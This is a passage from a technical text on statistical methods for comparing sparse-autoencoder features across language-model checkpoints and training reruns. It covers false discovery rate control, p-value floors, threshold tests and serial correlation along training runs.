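Here dₖⱼ is the difference at token j of document k, d̄ is the average over all tokens and N is the total number of tokens. Miller applied clustered standard errors to DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and got 1.34 instead of 0.44. Another option is to model the correlation with a random effect for each document. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that this assumes the same amount of correlation within every document, which is only an approximation if some documents are more repetitive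 than others.

The design effect also implies that extra computing time is better used on more documents than on longer ones. With r = 0.05, doubling the length of each document from 512 to 1,024 tokens cuts the variance by less than 2%, while doubling the number of documents halves it. This assumes the extra documents are independent, so the researcher should treat a group of near-copies of one licence agreement, or of files from one software project, as a single unit.

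### Rare features, frequency and strength

Most autoencoder features are inactive on most text. If a feature fires in one document in 1,000, a sample of 10,000 documents will contain only about ten nonzero differences, so the test's effective sample size will be about ten.

In such cases both the t-test and the sign-flip test can give very small p-values even though the feature's mean has not changed. Suppose a feature is active in 1% of documents. Among those, it rises by 1 unit in 95% and falls by 19 units in 5%, so its mean does not change. A sample of 2,000 documents should contain about 19 rises and one fall, but 37% of samples will contain no fall. With about 19 equal rises and no falls, the t-test gives a p-value of about 0.00001, and the sign-flip test gives an even smaller one.

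Testing many features makes this more serious, because BH may need accurate p-values far in the tail, where the normal approximation is least reliable. Fan, Hall and Yao, in *To how many simultaneous hypothesis tests can normal, Student's t or bootstrap…*, proved that the error rate of m simultaneous t-tests, each with n observations, stays accurate if log m grows more slowly than the cube root of n. Beyond that point, skewness is the main source of error. Calibrating each test by resampling the data (the bootstrap) allows log m to grow almost as fast as the square root of n, at least for bounded data. For a rare feature, the relevant n is roughly the number of documents in which it is active.

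A practical remedy is to test only features with enough nonzero differences. Flipping the sign of a zero changes nothing, so the smallest possible two-sided sign-flip p-value for a feature with k nonzero differences is 2/2ᵏ. If k is less than 20, the feature could never be the only one that BH flags among 32,768 at q = 0.10. Removing such features also leaves fewer tests, which raises the BH thresholds for the rest. DESeq2, a program for comparing gene activity, removes genes with low average counts for this reason. *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2* (Love, Huber and Anders, 2014) adds that the filter must be independent of the test statistic under the null hypothesis. The number of nonzero differences meets this condition for a sign-flip test with symmetric differences, because it does not depend on their signs.

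A feature's mean activation is the fraction of tokens on which it fires multiplied by its average strength when it fires. Suppose a feature fires on 2% of tokens with an average strength of 5 at the first checkpoint, and on 4% with an average strength of 2.5 at the second. The mean is 0.1 both times, so a test of the mean would miss a large change in behaviour.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, measured strength and frequency separately when they looked for features that distinguish preferred from rejected answers in training data. They measured strength as a feature's maximum activation in an answer and frequency as the number of times it fired. Longer answers give a feature more chances to fire, which complicated their comparison, but this problem does not arise when two checkpoints are run on the same documents.

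To test frequency, the researcher can replace Aₖ₁ and Aₖ₂ with the share of tokens on which the feature fires. Average strength needs more care, because a document in which the feature never fires has no value for it. Let Sₖ₁ be the feature's total activation in document k at checkpoint 1, Cₖ₁ the number of tokens on which it fires, C̄₁ the average of these counts and m₁ the total activation over all documents divided by the total count. Then m₂ − m₁ is the change in strength, and its standard error is approximately the standard deviation of

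eₖ = (Sₖ₂ − m₂Cₖ₂)/C̄₂ − (Sₖ₁ − m₁Cₖ₁)/C̄₁

divided by √n. Testing both frequency and strength for 32,768 features makes a family of 65,536 hypotheses. The two are not fully separate, since a feature that weakens may drop below the autoencoder's threshold on some tokens and so appear to fire less often.

### Testing for a change larger than δ

Love and colleagues argue that the usual null hypothesis in genetics, that a gene does not change at all, is implausible for many if not most genes. To show exactly zero change, a gene would have to be disconnected from everything the treatment affects, but regulatory networks in cells are highly interconnected. The same argument applies to neural networks. Training changes many weights at once, and most features depend on many of them, so few features will have exactly the same mean at two checkpoints.

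Whether a test detects a tiny change depends on the sample size. If a feature's mean shifts by 0.01 standard deviations of dₖ, the expected test statistic is 0.01 × √n. That is 1 with 10,000 documents, which is easily mistaken for noise, and 10 with a million, which gives a p-value of around 10⁻²³. With a million documents, BH would flag nearly every feature. Nearly every feature did change, so the false discovery proportion could be close to zero, but the list would be of little use.

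A more useful null hypothesis is that the mean changed by no more than some amount δ, in either direction. A method called TREAT, which geneticists developed for this purpose, computes the p-value as if the true change were exactly δ, the hardest case to tell apart from a larger change. In the form that *Topconfects*, a paper on ranking genes, gives it, the p-value is

p(δ) = 1 − F((|d̄| − δ)/SE) + 1 − F((|d̄| + δ)/SE),

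where F is the cumulative distribution function of the t distribution and SE is the standard error of d̄. With δ = 0 this is the ordinary two-sided t-test. Suppose that d̄ is 0.12 standard deviations, δ is 0.10 and there are 10,000 documents, so that SE is 0.01. The ordinary test statistic is 12, but p(δ) is only 0.023. For the feature that shifted by 0.01, p(δ) is close to 1 even with a million documents.

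Running BH on the ordinary p-values and then keeping only the features with large estimated changes can lose control of the FDR. *edgeR v4*, which describes another program for gene data, warns against such shortcuts for this reason. For example, BH might flag 1,000 features, of which 100 are false discoveries. If those 100 are rare features with noisy estimates, a researcher who keeps the 150 largest estimates could keep all of them.

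A large p(δ) does not show that a feature stayed the same. To show that, the researcher has to reverse the hypotheses, making "the change is at least δ" the null. In the standard method, which Hemerik describes, the researcher tests one null hypothesis that the feature rose by δ or more and another that it fell by δ or more, and concludes that the change is smaller than δ only if both are rejected.

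Choosing δ is partly a judgement about which changes are worth studying. Standard deviations of document averages are a poor unit because they shrink as documents get longer, so the same δ would represent different changes in different samples. A percentage of the feature's earlier mean is easier to interpret and works with a paired test. A rise of more than 10% means that Aₖ₂ − 1.1Aₖ₁ has a positive mean, and a fall of more than 10% means that 0.9Aₖ₁ − Aₖ₂ does. The researcher runs both one-sided tests and doubles the smaller p-value. This rule also needs a minimum absolute change, because a feature that starts near zero can double without becoming noticeable.

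Another possible standard is how much the same feature varies between reruns. An effect on the model's behaviour would be a more meaningful standard, but the size of a shift may predict that effect poorly, since Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between a feature's shift and its steering effect.

The researcher has to fix δ before the test, whichever unit it is in. Trying several values and reporting only the most attractive list would undermine the error guarantee. Every feature flagged at a larger δ is also flagged at a smaller one, and *Topconfects* uses this nesting to rank genes by the size of change that the data support. A researcher who is unsure about δ could report the number of flagged features at each of several values.

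### Choosing hypotheses and testing them on different documents

All these tests assume the researcher chose the hypotheses without looking at the test documents. Suppose none of 32,768 features has changed, and a researcher picks the 1,000 with the largest test statistics and runs BH on those alone. Their p-values are all below about 0.03, so BH at q = 0.10 flags all 1,000. Running BH on all 32,768 would usually flag none.

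Choosing a direction from the data can cause an even larger error. Researchers often define a feature as the direction of the average difference between two sets of activations. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, has 768-dimensional activations at each layer. If the differences between two checkpoints were pure noise, equally large in every dimension, their average would still not be exactly zero. Testing for a change along the direction of that average, on the same documents, would give a test statistic of about √768, or 28.

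Searching for the most interesting pair of checkpoints has a similar effect. With 35 checkpoints there are 34 neighbouring pairs. If the tests were independent and a feature never changed, the smallest of its 34 p-values would fall below 0.05 about 83% of the time.

The remedy is to choose features, directions, checkpoints and δ on one set of documents and compute p-values on another. If the 1,000 features from the first example got new p-values on fresh documents, BH would treat them like any other 1,000 unchanged features. Guo and colleagues split their data this way, using 7,063 prompts to select autoencoder features and a separate 1,755 to estimate the effects of changing them.

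The split has to keep each document and any near-copies on the same side, and the documents used to train the autoencoder or crosscoder belong on the selection side. Splitting a fixed sample in half makes the standard error about 1.4 times larger, but the researcher can usually collect more text.

Bhalla and colleagues used a weaker safeguard. They calculated each effect separately on two halves of their data and kept the effects that had the same sign in both. An effect that was pure noise would pass this check half the time, so the check can remove unstable results but can't replace a test on new documents.

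### A test of 24,576 features in GPT-2

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, tested every feature of an autoencoder for GPT-2 small for a difference between prompts the model got right and prompts it got wrong. Comparing two checkpoints takes the same form of analysis. Each of the 300 prompts described one person giving an object to another, and the model had to complete the sentence with the recipient's name. It succeeded on 239 and failed on 61.

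For each prompt, they averaged each feature's activation over the last three tokens, which gave one value per prompt and avoided treating tokens as observations. Since the failed and successful prompts were different texts, they could not use a paired test. They used Welch's t-test, which compares two separate groups without assuming equal variances:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

They set the degrees of freedom to the size of the smaller group minus one, here 60, which makes the p-values slightly larger and the test more conservative. After Holm's correction at the 0.05 level, 146 of the 24,576 features were significant.

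The most strongly associated feature was on average 56 times more active on failed prompts. Its automatic label was about cryptographic keys, and it fired almost only on the 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys". The model failed on 42 of these and on 19 of the other 255. When Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the 45 prompts and repeated the tests, only five features were significant. Lower power may explain some of this drop, since only 19 failures remained, but the largest effect also fell from 2.93 to 1.40 standard deviations.

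Most of the 146 rejections may well be correct as claims about mean activation, because features that respond to "keys" are more active on the failed prompts. But the 300 prompts used only eight different objects, and prompts with the same object tended to succeed or fail together. For a claim about failure in general, the objects are closer to independent units than the prompts are. A comparison of checkpoints could go wrong in the same way if its documents came from a handful of templates.

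Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi also repeated the analysis on four newly generated sets of prompts. The model failed on at least 75% of the "keys" prompts in every set, but the original top-ranked feature did not rank first in any of them. The features that did rank first had all shown large effects in the original data, so the new runs cast doubt on the ranking more than on the associations.

They preferred Holm to BH because they planned to interpret each significant feature by reading its description, and wanted stronger protection against error for each one. The usual argument for BH is that a researcher who plans to follow up every result can tolerate some false leads, which assumes that the follow-up can expose them. Reading descriptions is a weak check, because a plausible label can make almost any feature look meaningful. In this study, the label suggested that the model was confusing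 door keys with cryptographic ones, but switching the feature off did not help, and accuracy on the "keys" prompts went from 6.7% to 4.4%. Holm suits a list that people will interpret directly, while BH is better if every flagged feature will be tested with an experiment like this one or on new documents.

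## Comparing a change with the variation between reruns

A paired test on documents can establish that a feature differs between two particular checkpoints. It can't establish that the training stage between them causes the difference, because the same recipe with a different random seed might have left the feature unchanged or moved it the other way. The seed sets the order of the training examples and often some of the starting weights. Testing more documents makes it more certain that the two checkpoints differ, but reruns with different seeds are needed to show that the training stage is the cause.

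We can write the change that a researcher measures in one run as

d = μ + b + e.

Here μ is the average change over all possible reruns, b is this run's deviation from that average, and e is the noise from sampling documents. The null hypothesis of the document-level test is that μ + b is zero, while the claim about the training stage concerns μ. Suppose μ is zero, b has a standard deviation of 0.02 between reruns, and the differences between documents have a standard deviation of 0.25, as in the earlier example. The paired test then gives a p-value below 0.05 in 47% of runs with 1,000 documents and in 94% of runs with 100,000. These rejections are correct about the two checkpoints, so BH is not designed to remove them, but a researcher who attributed them to the training recipe would be wrong.

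The variation between runs can easily be larger than the sampling error that researchers usually quote. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) kept the data, recipe and benchmark of a fine-tuning experiment fixed, changed only the seed, and found that the variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error.

### Reruns of fine-tuning on Qwen3-1.7B

In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) compared how far fine-tuning moves a model with how far apart two runs of the same fine-tuning end up. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate example answers, on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. They trained it for 29 steps on 900 examples of function calling, in which a model writes a correctly formatted call to a piece of software. They used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices, which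 in this case equaled 0.37% of the model's parameters. They then repeated the original run four times, each with a different seed.

They measured each model with a co-activation graph. Two fixed autoencoders with 32,768 features each read layers 14 and 22 at the last token of 500 prompts. An edge links a feature in layer 14 to one in layer 22, and its weight is the average product of their activations, counting only the largest products on each prompt. The 10,000 heaviest edges form a set E, and the distance between two models is

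D = 1 − |E ∩ E′| / |E ∪ E′|,

which is 0 if the models share all their edges and 1 if they share none.

The SFT reruns were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, and the fine-tuned models were 0.057 to 0.061 from the base model. Changing the seed therefore moved the graph more than half as far as fine-tuning did, but every fine-tuned model was still further from the base model than any two reruns were from each other.

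| Training | Reruns | Distance between reruns | Distance from the base | Further than every pair of reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 4 | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT on Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 4 | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 4 | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 4 | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
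| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 5 | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

(The first SFT row counts the original run as well as the four reruns.)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Some of the distances between the DPO-trained models and the base model were within the range for reruns and some were above it, and longer training did not increase them. In an earlier analysis, the counts for 12, 29 and 60 steps had been 0, 2 and 4 out of 4, so the effect seemed to grow with training. Chen and colleagues then found that computing the base model's graph on a different type of GPU moved it by 0.037, about as far as changing the seed did. When they computed every graph on the same type of GPU, the trend disappeared, and they withdrew the claim.

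GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, which here rewarded correct function calls. None of its five runs was further from the base than the two most distant reruns were from each other. Yet GRPO raised accuracy on 100 held-out tasks by 36 percentage points (95% confidence interval 21 to 50), so the training clearly had an effect that the graph could not separate from the variation between runs. Those runs also differed in length, and one used a different reward, which widened the range of distances between them and made a change harder to detect.

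Even the SFT result concerns the model's activations as a whole and does not show which features changed. When Chen and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoders with random directions, SFT stood out just as clearly from the variation among the GRPO runs.

Chen and colleagues found less support for a causal interpretation. Most of the edges that SFT removed from the graph led to a single feature in layer 22, which responds to numbers, whitespace and markup. Switching off the layer-14 features at the other end raised this feature's activation by 4.9% in the base model and 5.7% in the fine-tuned one, so the causal link was no weaker after SFT. In a larger experiment with 4,816 prompts, they disrupted the features whose edges appeared only in the SFT graph. At the 10,000-edge cut-off, this changed the fine-tuned model's output 12 times as much as disrupting random features that fired about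 as often (3.5 times when they compared medians). If SFT had built a new mechanism from these features, disrupting them should have had more effect in the fine-tuned model than in the base model, relative to disrupting features whose edges appeared only in the base graph. The relative effect was slightly smaller in the fine-tuned model, both at this cut-off and at 5,000 edges. At 2,000 edges, the base-only features failed a preliminary check. Chen and colleagues therefore claim a change in structure but make no claim about mechanism.

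### What k reruns can establish

The distance from the base model to the original SFT model was 17.8 standard deviations above the mean distance between reruns. That standard deviation comes from only six distances between four runs. Assuming a normal distribution would give a p-value of around 10⁻⁷⁰, but Chen and colleagues proved that without further assumptions, k reruns cannot give a p-value below 1/(k + 1), however large the effect.

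The null hypothesis is that the base and the k reruns are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the probability of any result. A model is the odd one out if it is farther from every other model than any two of the others are from each other.

1. Under exchangeability, each of the k + 1 models has the same probability of being the odd one out.
2. Two models cannot both be. If A and C were, take any third model G. Because A is the odd one out, the distance AG must exceed CG. Because C is, CG must exceed AG. Both cannot hold.
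3. The k + 1 events therefore have equal probabilities that sum to at most 1, so the probability that the base is the odd one out is at most 1/(k + 1).

With four reruns, the bound is 1/5. Exchangeability does not support a bound of 1/7 from counting the six pairs, because the pairs share runs. If the researcher compares only one fine-tuned model with the base, the bound is weaker, at 1/k. Chen and colleagues later made 20 SFT runs, and all 20 were further from the base than the runs in any of the 190 pairs were from each other, which gives p ≤ 1/21.

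They add that a base model is not just another run, since every run starts from it, and they do not claim that the bound is conservative. An example with a single feature shows one way the assumption can fail. Suppose each rerun changes the feature by a shared amount c plus independent noise with variance σ². The average squared difference is c² + σ² between the base and a rerun, but 2σ² between two reruns. If c is smaller than σ, the base will typically be closer to the reruns than they are to each other, even though they all share the shift c. A base-to-rerun distance within the range of distances between reruns is therefore weak evidence that training had no effect.

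Comparing two recipes avoids treating the base as a run. At 29 steps, all four SFT runs were further from the base than all four DPO runs. If the recipe made no difference, the 70 ways of dividing eight runs into two groups of four would be equally likely. Only two separate the groups completely, so the p-value is 2/70, or 1/35. This shows that the recipes differ in their effect, but it does not isolate the effect of the training objective, because SFT also used different data, a learning rate ten times higher and a different amount of dropout.

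### How a p-value floor limits BH

Chen and colleagues tested one distance for the whole graph. Applying their bound to each feature separately would be a new application, and BH would make very heavy demands on it. Since the BH threshold at rank r is rq/m, p-values that cannot fall below a floor f allow r rejections among m hypotheses only if

r/m ≥ f/q.

With k reruns, the smallest possible p-value is f = 1/(k + 1). At q = 0.05, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) therefore needs at least 19 reruns even if it flags every feature, and at least 1,999 if it flags 1% of them. Four reruns are too few to flag any feature. With 20, BH can flag features only if at least 31,208 of the 32,768 have the smallest possible p-value.

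For other tests, the smallest possible p-value falls much faster as the number of runs grows. In this table, C(2n, n) is the number of ways to divide 2n runs into two groups of n. The middle columns give the minimum number of runs for BH at q = 0.05.

| Test | Smallest two-sided p-value | All flagged | 1% flagged | One of 32,768 flagged | What it assumes under the null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
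| Base against k reruns | 1/(k + 1) | 19 | 1,999 | 655,359 | Base and reruns are exchangeable |
| Permutation, n runs of each of two recipes | 2/C(2n, n) | 8 | 16 | 24 | All 2n runs are exchangeable |
| Sign flips on the changes in k runs | 2/2ᵏ | 6 | 12 | 21 | Changes are independent and symmetric about zero |
| t-test on the changes in k runs | No floor | – | – | – | Changes are independent and normal |

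These are minimums, which assume that every flagged feature gives the most extreme result possible.

The sign-flip test treats the base model as a fixed starting point. This suits fine-tuning, but the test would also flag a feature that falls after training on any data. To attribute a change to particular training data, the researcher needs a control recipe, such as the same number of steps on unrelated text, and can then use the two-group permutation test. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) describes a weakness of the permutation test using the example of many small clinical trials with eight participants each. The smallest possible one-sided p-value in each trial is 1/70, or 0.014, so often no result remains significant after correcting across many trials.

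More computing time does not lower the smallest p-value possible with five runs, because five runs have only 32 sign patterns however often the researcher samples them. *Moment based gene set tests* (2014) distinguishes this kind of limit, which is set by the data, from the limit that comes from drawing too few random permutations, which more draws can lower.

Random draws can also make p-values too small. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) shows that this happens when the researcher leaves out the 1s that the earlier sign-flip formula adds to both counts. With 1,000 random permutations for each of 30,000 unchanged genes, about 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero and pass any correction at any level.

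### Assuming a normal distribution

A t-test across seeds has no floor on its p-value, because it uses the size of the changes as well as their signs or ranks. Gogulapati (2026) reported both kinds of result for the same data in *Topological Dynamics Under Non-Stationary Supervision*. Gogulapati trained a small image classifier on correct labels, on randomly shuffled labels, and on labels reshuffled at every pass through the data, using five seeds for each. For a given seed, the three models shared their initial weights and example order. One of the measurements, total persistence, summarises the loops in the arrangement of a layer's weight vectors.

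Averaged over training, this measure was higher with correct labels than with fixed shuffled labels under all five seeds. The mean difference was 1.62, or 6.5 times the standard deviation of the five differences. But with five seeds, a two-sided sign-flip test cannot give a p-value below 2/32, or 0.0625, and Holm's correction for seven comparisons raised the p-value to 0.4375. A t-test on the same five differences would give an uncorrected p-value of about 0.00013. This is nearly 500 times smaller than 0.0625 because the t-test assumes that the differences are normally distributed, and five values are far too few to check that assumption so far into the tail. The 22 checkpoints that Gogulapati saved from each run do not add to the sample size, since the seeds are the independent units.

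The t-test also has little power with so few runs. If BH at q = 0.05 flags 1% of features, the p-value cut-off is 0.0005. With five runs, a feature meets that cut-off only if its mean change is at least 4.6 times its standard deviation between runs.

### Pooling null values over features

Combining the permutation results of all features into one null distribution also lowers the smallest possible p-value. Eight runs, four from each of two recipes, can be divided into two equal groups in 35 ways, ignoring which group comes first. Computing a test statistic for each of 32,768 features under every division gives about 1.15 million values. The smallest possible p-value is then about 0.0000009, which is low enough for BH to flag a single feature.

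*False discovery rate control with compound p-values* proves that this kind of pooling gives "compound" p-values without assuming anything about the shape of the data's distribution. Compound p-values are valid on average over the unchanged features, but individual ones may not be, so the usual BH guarantee does not directly apply.

The difference matters when some features are noisier than others. Suppose that 5% of features vary three times as much between reruns as the rest, and that all the noise is normal. A change of six times the quiet features' standard deviation has a pooled p-value of 0.0023, but noise alone will produce a change that large in a noisy feature 4.6% of the time. Nearly all the false alarms will therefore come from the noisy features. Real changes in quiet features also become harder to detect, because a change of four times their standard deviation gets a pooled p-value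 of 0.009 instead of 0.00006. Dividing each feature's change by its own standard deviation between runs would reduce the problem, although four runs per group give only a rough estimate of that standard deviation.

Geneticists have disagreed about this tradeoff. *Gene set enrichment analysis for non-monotone association and multiple experimental categories* notes that a shared null distribution needs about 1,000 permutations, compared with 10,000 for separate ones, but favors separate ones because the gene sets do not always behave alike. It also reports that with 1,000 permutations, the estimated FDR for one gene set ranged from 0.09 to 0.38 depending on the random seed. *Detecting differentially expressed genes for syndromes* uses a shared null distribution, but builds it only from genes with an initial p-value of at least 0.1. Genes that really changed would make the distribution too wide,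 because shuffling their group labels mixes high and low values.

The null values can also come from outside the comparison. Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, studied BH with p-values based on a single sample of null values that all the tests share, as when astronomers calibrate a search for faint galaxies. They proved bounds on its FDR and found that the sample should contain about m/(q × max(1, k)) values, where k is now the number of effects large enough to detect. For 32,768 features, of which 328 have detectable changes, that is about 2,000 values at q = 0.05. This is almost the same number as the 1,999 reruns above, but a single pair of reruns already supplies 32,768 differences. (If the test compares one run with the base, the researcher should divide these differences by √2, because both reruns contribute noise.)

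The saving depends on exchangeability across features, meaning that an unchanged feature's statistic must be interchangeable with the null values. Unequal noise can break this assumption, and so can an unusual run that shifts thousands of correlated features at once. Eight runs provide only eight observations of such shifts, even if they yield a million pooled values. *Clipper*, a method for biological data, controls the FDR without p-values, because valid p-values require either reasonable assumptions about the distribution or many replicates, and biologists often have neither.

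### Noise floors from other models

If reruns would take too much compute, models trained for another purpose can serve as a rough control. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) worked with model organisms, which are models trained to behave oddly so that researchers can test interpretability methods on them. One group stated false facts about baking cakes, another favoured Italian food, and a third brought up submarines in military discussions.

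For the models based on Gemma 3 1B, they ranked autoencoder features by how much their activation rose during the training and kept up to 150. A language model then judged what share of these features had labels related to the odd behaviour. To estimate how often such matches arise by chance, they also had the features of the Italian-food models judged for labels related to submarines, and those of the submarine models for labels related to Italian food. They fitted a distribution to seven of these control scores and set the noise floor at its 95th percentile.

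On prompts unrelated to the behaviour, only one of 12 models scored above its floor, at 0.062 against 0.057. This is weak evidence of a real signal, because if the scores were independent and no model had a real signal, at least one of the 12 would exceed an accurate 95th-percentile floor 46% of the time. Seven control scores are also too few to estimate a 95th percentile accurately, and Szablewski and colleagues found that some of their floors were above every control score and others were below several.

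This kind of floor mixes differences between training runs with errors by the judge and coincidental matches between labels. To examine training variation separately, the researchers retrained each of the seven cake-baking variants of another small model, OLMo2-1B, with two new orderings of the data. Scores from three other interpretability methods changed much less between orderings than between training methods. But those methods rarely detected the cake-baking behaviour, so their scores could not vary much, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the check on the other two behaviours.

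## Drift and serial correlation along a training run

Repeating a training run takes a lot of compute, and a public model often comes with many checkpoints from a single run. A researcher might therefore use those checkpoints as the observations instead of reruns. For example, they might record a feature's mean activation at 100 successive checkpoints and test whether a line fitted to the values has a nonzero slope, or compare the 50 values before some event with the 50 after it. Testing 32,768 features this way gives one p-value per feature for BH.

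These observations are not independent. In the simplest form of training, each update is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηgₜ,

where θₜ is the list of weights at step t, η is the learning rate and gₜ is the gradient on a random batch of data. The noise from one batch stays in the weights until later updates undo it, so a feature that is unusually high at one checkpoint will probably still be high at the next.

A series is stationary if its mean, its variance and the correlations between its values stay the same over time. Neither BH nor the stricter Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure (BY) assumes stationarity. BY runs BH at level q/Hₘ, where Hₘ = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m, and controls the FDR under any dependence among the p-values. Both procedures require valid p-values, however, and many time-series tests produce them only if the series is stationary. The paired test on documents does not require stationarity, because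 it treats the two checkpoints as fixed.

### Why 100 checkpoints can be worth three

The standard model of serial correlation is the first-order autoregression, or AR(1):

xₜ − μ = φ(xₜ₋₁ − μ) + eₜ

Here μ is the feature's long-run mean, the eₜ are independent noise, and φ is the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints. Checkpoints k apart have correlation φᵏ. In a long series, the variance of the average of n values is about

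(σ²/n) × (1 + φ)/(1 − φ),

where σ² is the variance of one value. With φ = 0.95 the second factor is 39, so 100 checkpoints carry as much information about the mean as 2.6 independent values. (An exact calculation for a series of only 100 gives 3.2.) Saving checkpoints twice as often would not help. There would be 200 values, but the correlation between neighbours would rise to 0.975, and the effective sample size would still be 2.6.

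Suppose none of the 32,768 features has any tendency to change, and each follows this model independently of the others. An ordinary t-test of the first 50 checkpoints against the last 50 uses a standard error about six times too small and gives a p-value below 0.05 about 75% of the time. At q = 0.10, BH would flag roughly 25,000 of them.

BY would still flag about 21,000 features. It divides q by Hₘ, which is about 11 with this many features. That raises the cut-off for the t-statistic only from about 1.8 to 2.8, while the t-statistics have a standard deviation of about six. BY protects against dependence between the p-values of different features, but here each p-value is wrong on its own.

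The test needs a standard error that accounts for serial correlation, but that correlation is hard to estimate from a short series. With 100 values and a true φ of 0.95, the usual estimate averages about 0.91. Using 0.91 would make the variance factor 21 instead of 39, so the corrected test would still reject too often.

### Trends in a random walk

If φ is 1, nothing pulls the feature back towards a mean, and the series is a random walk. It has no trend, since each step is equally likely to go up or down, but its path usually looks as if it has one. Nelson and Kang (1983) showed in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* that a straight line fitted to a random walk explains about 44% of its variance, however long the series is. The t-statistic for the slope depends on this share, R², through

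t² = (n − 2)R²/(1 − R²).

With R² = 0.44, the t-statistic is 8.8 for 100 checkpoints and 28 for 1,000. It grows like √n because the ordinary standard error shrinks too fast. If each step has a standard deviation of 1, the fitted slope varies by about 1.1/√n across random walks, while the formula gives a standard error of about 0.9/n. A 5% test on 100 checkpoints will detect a trend in nearly nine out of ten random walks. BY's divisor depends on the number of features, not the length of the series, so the correction fails when the series is long enough.

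Two drifting paths, such as a feature's activation and the validation loss, can also appear related when they are not. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) simulated 100 pairs of independent random walks, each 50 steps long. The usual 5% test was significant for about three-quarters of the pairs, and they calculated that the cut-off for t should have been 11.2 instead of about 2. With five unrelated walks as explanatory variables, the test rejected the hypothesis of no relationship 96% of the time. Peter Phillips later proved that the t-statistic grows like √n, where n is the number of steps, in regressions of a random walk on either time or an unrelated walk (reviewed in Ventosa-Santaulària, 2009, *Spurious Regression*).

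A fitted line may still describe the path well. Phillips (2010) argues in *The Mysteries of Trend* that a smooth curve can approximate a random path if we treat its coefficients as random too. In a training run, the feature did end higher than it began, but the slope is no evidence that training pushes it upward or that it would rise again in a rerun.

Subtracting the fitted line from a random walk leaves spurious patterns. *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* (Nelson and Kang, 1981) shows that the expected autocorrelations of a detrended random walk resemble those of a cycle lasting 83% of the length of the series. With 100 checkpoints, many features would seem to share a cycle of about 83 checkpoints. The 1983 paper also reports that pairs of detrended random walks appear correlated with each other, and that a standard correction for autocorrelation only partly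 removes the bias towards finding a trend.

A low Durbin-Watson statistic is a simple warning sign. The statistic is the sum of squared differences between successive residuals divided by the sum of squared residuals. It is near 2 when the residuals are uncorrelated and near 0 when successive residuals are strongly positively correlated. In Granger and Newbold's regressions of one random walk on another, it averaged 0.32. Durlauf and Phillips (1986), in *Trends Versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis*, found it valuable for judging whether a series is stationary, while standard F tests were poor at distinguishing trends from random walks.

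Granger and Newbold recommended differencing, which replaces each value with its change since the previous one, though they warned against treating it as a cure for every series. Their tests on differenced random walks rejected the null hypothesis between 2% and 10% of the time, close to the intended 5%. When they added independent noise to the walks, the rejection rate was 7% to 13%. A feature measured on fresh documents at every checkpoint would resemble this noisier case, because each measurement adds its own sampling error.

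A single path can also establish little about a trend, because the average of its differences, (xₙ − x₁)/(n − 1), depends only on the first and last checkpoints. If the steps are independent with standard deviation s, the checkpoints in between help only to estimate s, and a two-sided 5% test on 100 checkpoints detects a trend only if the feature's first and last values differ by at least about 20s.

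### What changes during training

Two other standard methods allow for serial correlation. Block resampling cuts the series into stretches of consecutive values and resamples whole stretches, which preserves the correlation inside each one. A long-run variance estimate adds up the covariances between values at different distances in time:

ω² = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + ...)

Here γₖ is the covariance between values k checkpoints apart, and the variance of the average is about ω²/n.

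Both methods need a series much longer than the distance over which its checkpoints are correlated. With φ = 0.95, checkpoints 40 apart still have a correlation of 0.13, and 100 checkpoints contain only two and a half blocks of 40. A long-run variance estimate has to leave out covariances beyond some lag. If the researcher stopped after ten checkpoints, the common Bartlett weights, which decline steadily to zero, would give a variance factor of 9.2 instead of 39, even with every covariance known exactly.

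These methods also need the series, or its differences, to have the same statistical properties throughout the run. Training breaks this condition in several ways, so more checkpoints would not be enough.

| Source | Differences between checkpoints | Block resampling | Long-run variance estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate warm-up and decay | Their variance rises, then shrinks | Early and late blocks are not interchangeable | The stretch with the largest steps dominates |
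| Fast early learning | A few early differences dwarf the rest | Results depend on how often an early block comes up | The early rise counts as noise and hides later changes |
| New data mixture | One large difference, or a new average slope | Resampled series mix the old and new levels | The shift counts as noise, so the test loses power |
| Loss spike | A large jump, often followed by a jump back | One block contains the whole spike | The estimate depends heavily on the number of distances included |
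| Growth of activation norms | Nearly every raw feature drifts, in growing steps | Early blocks are too small in scale to stand in for late ones | One figure is too large for early checkpoints and too small for late ones |

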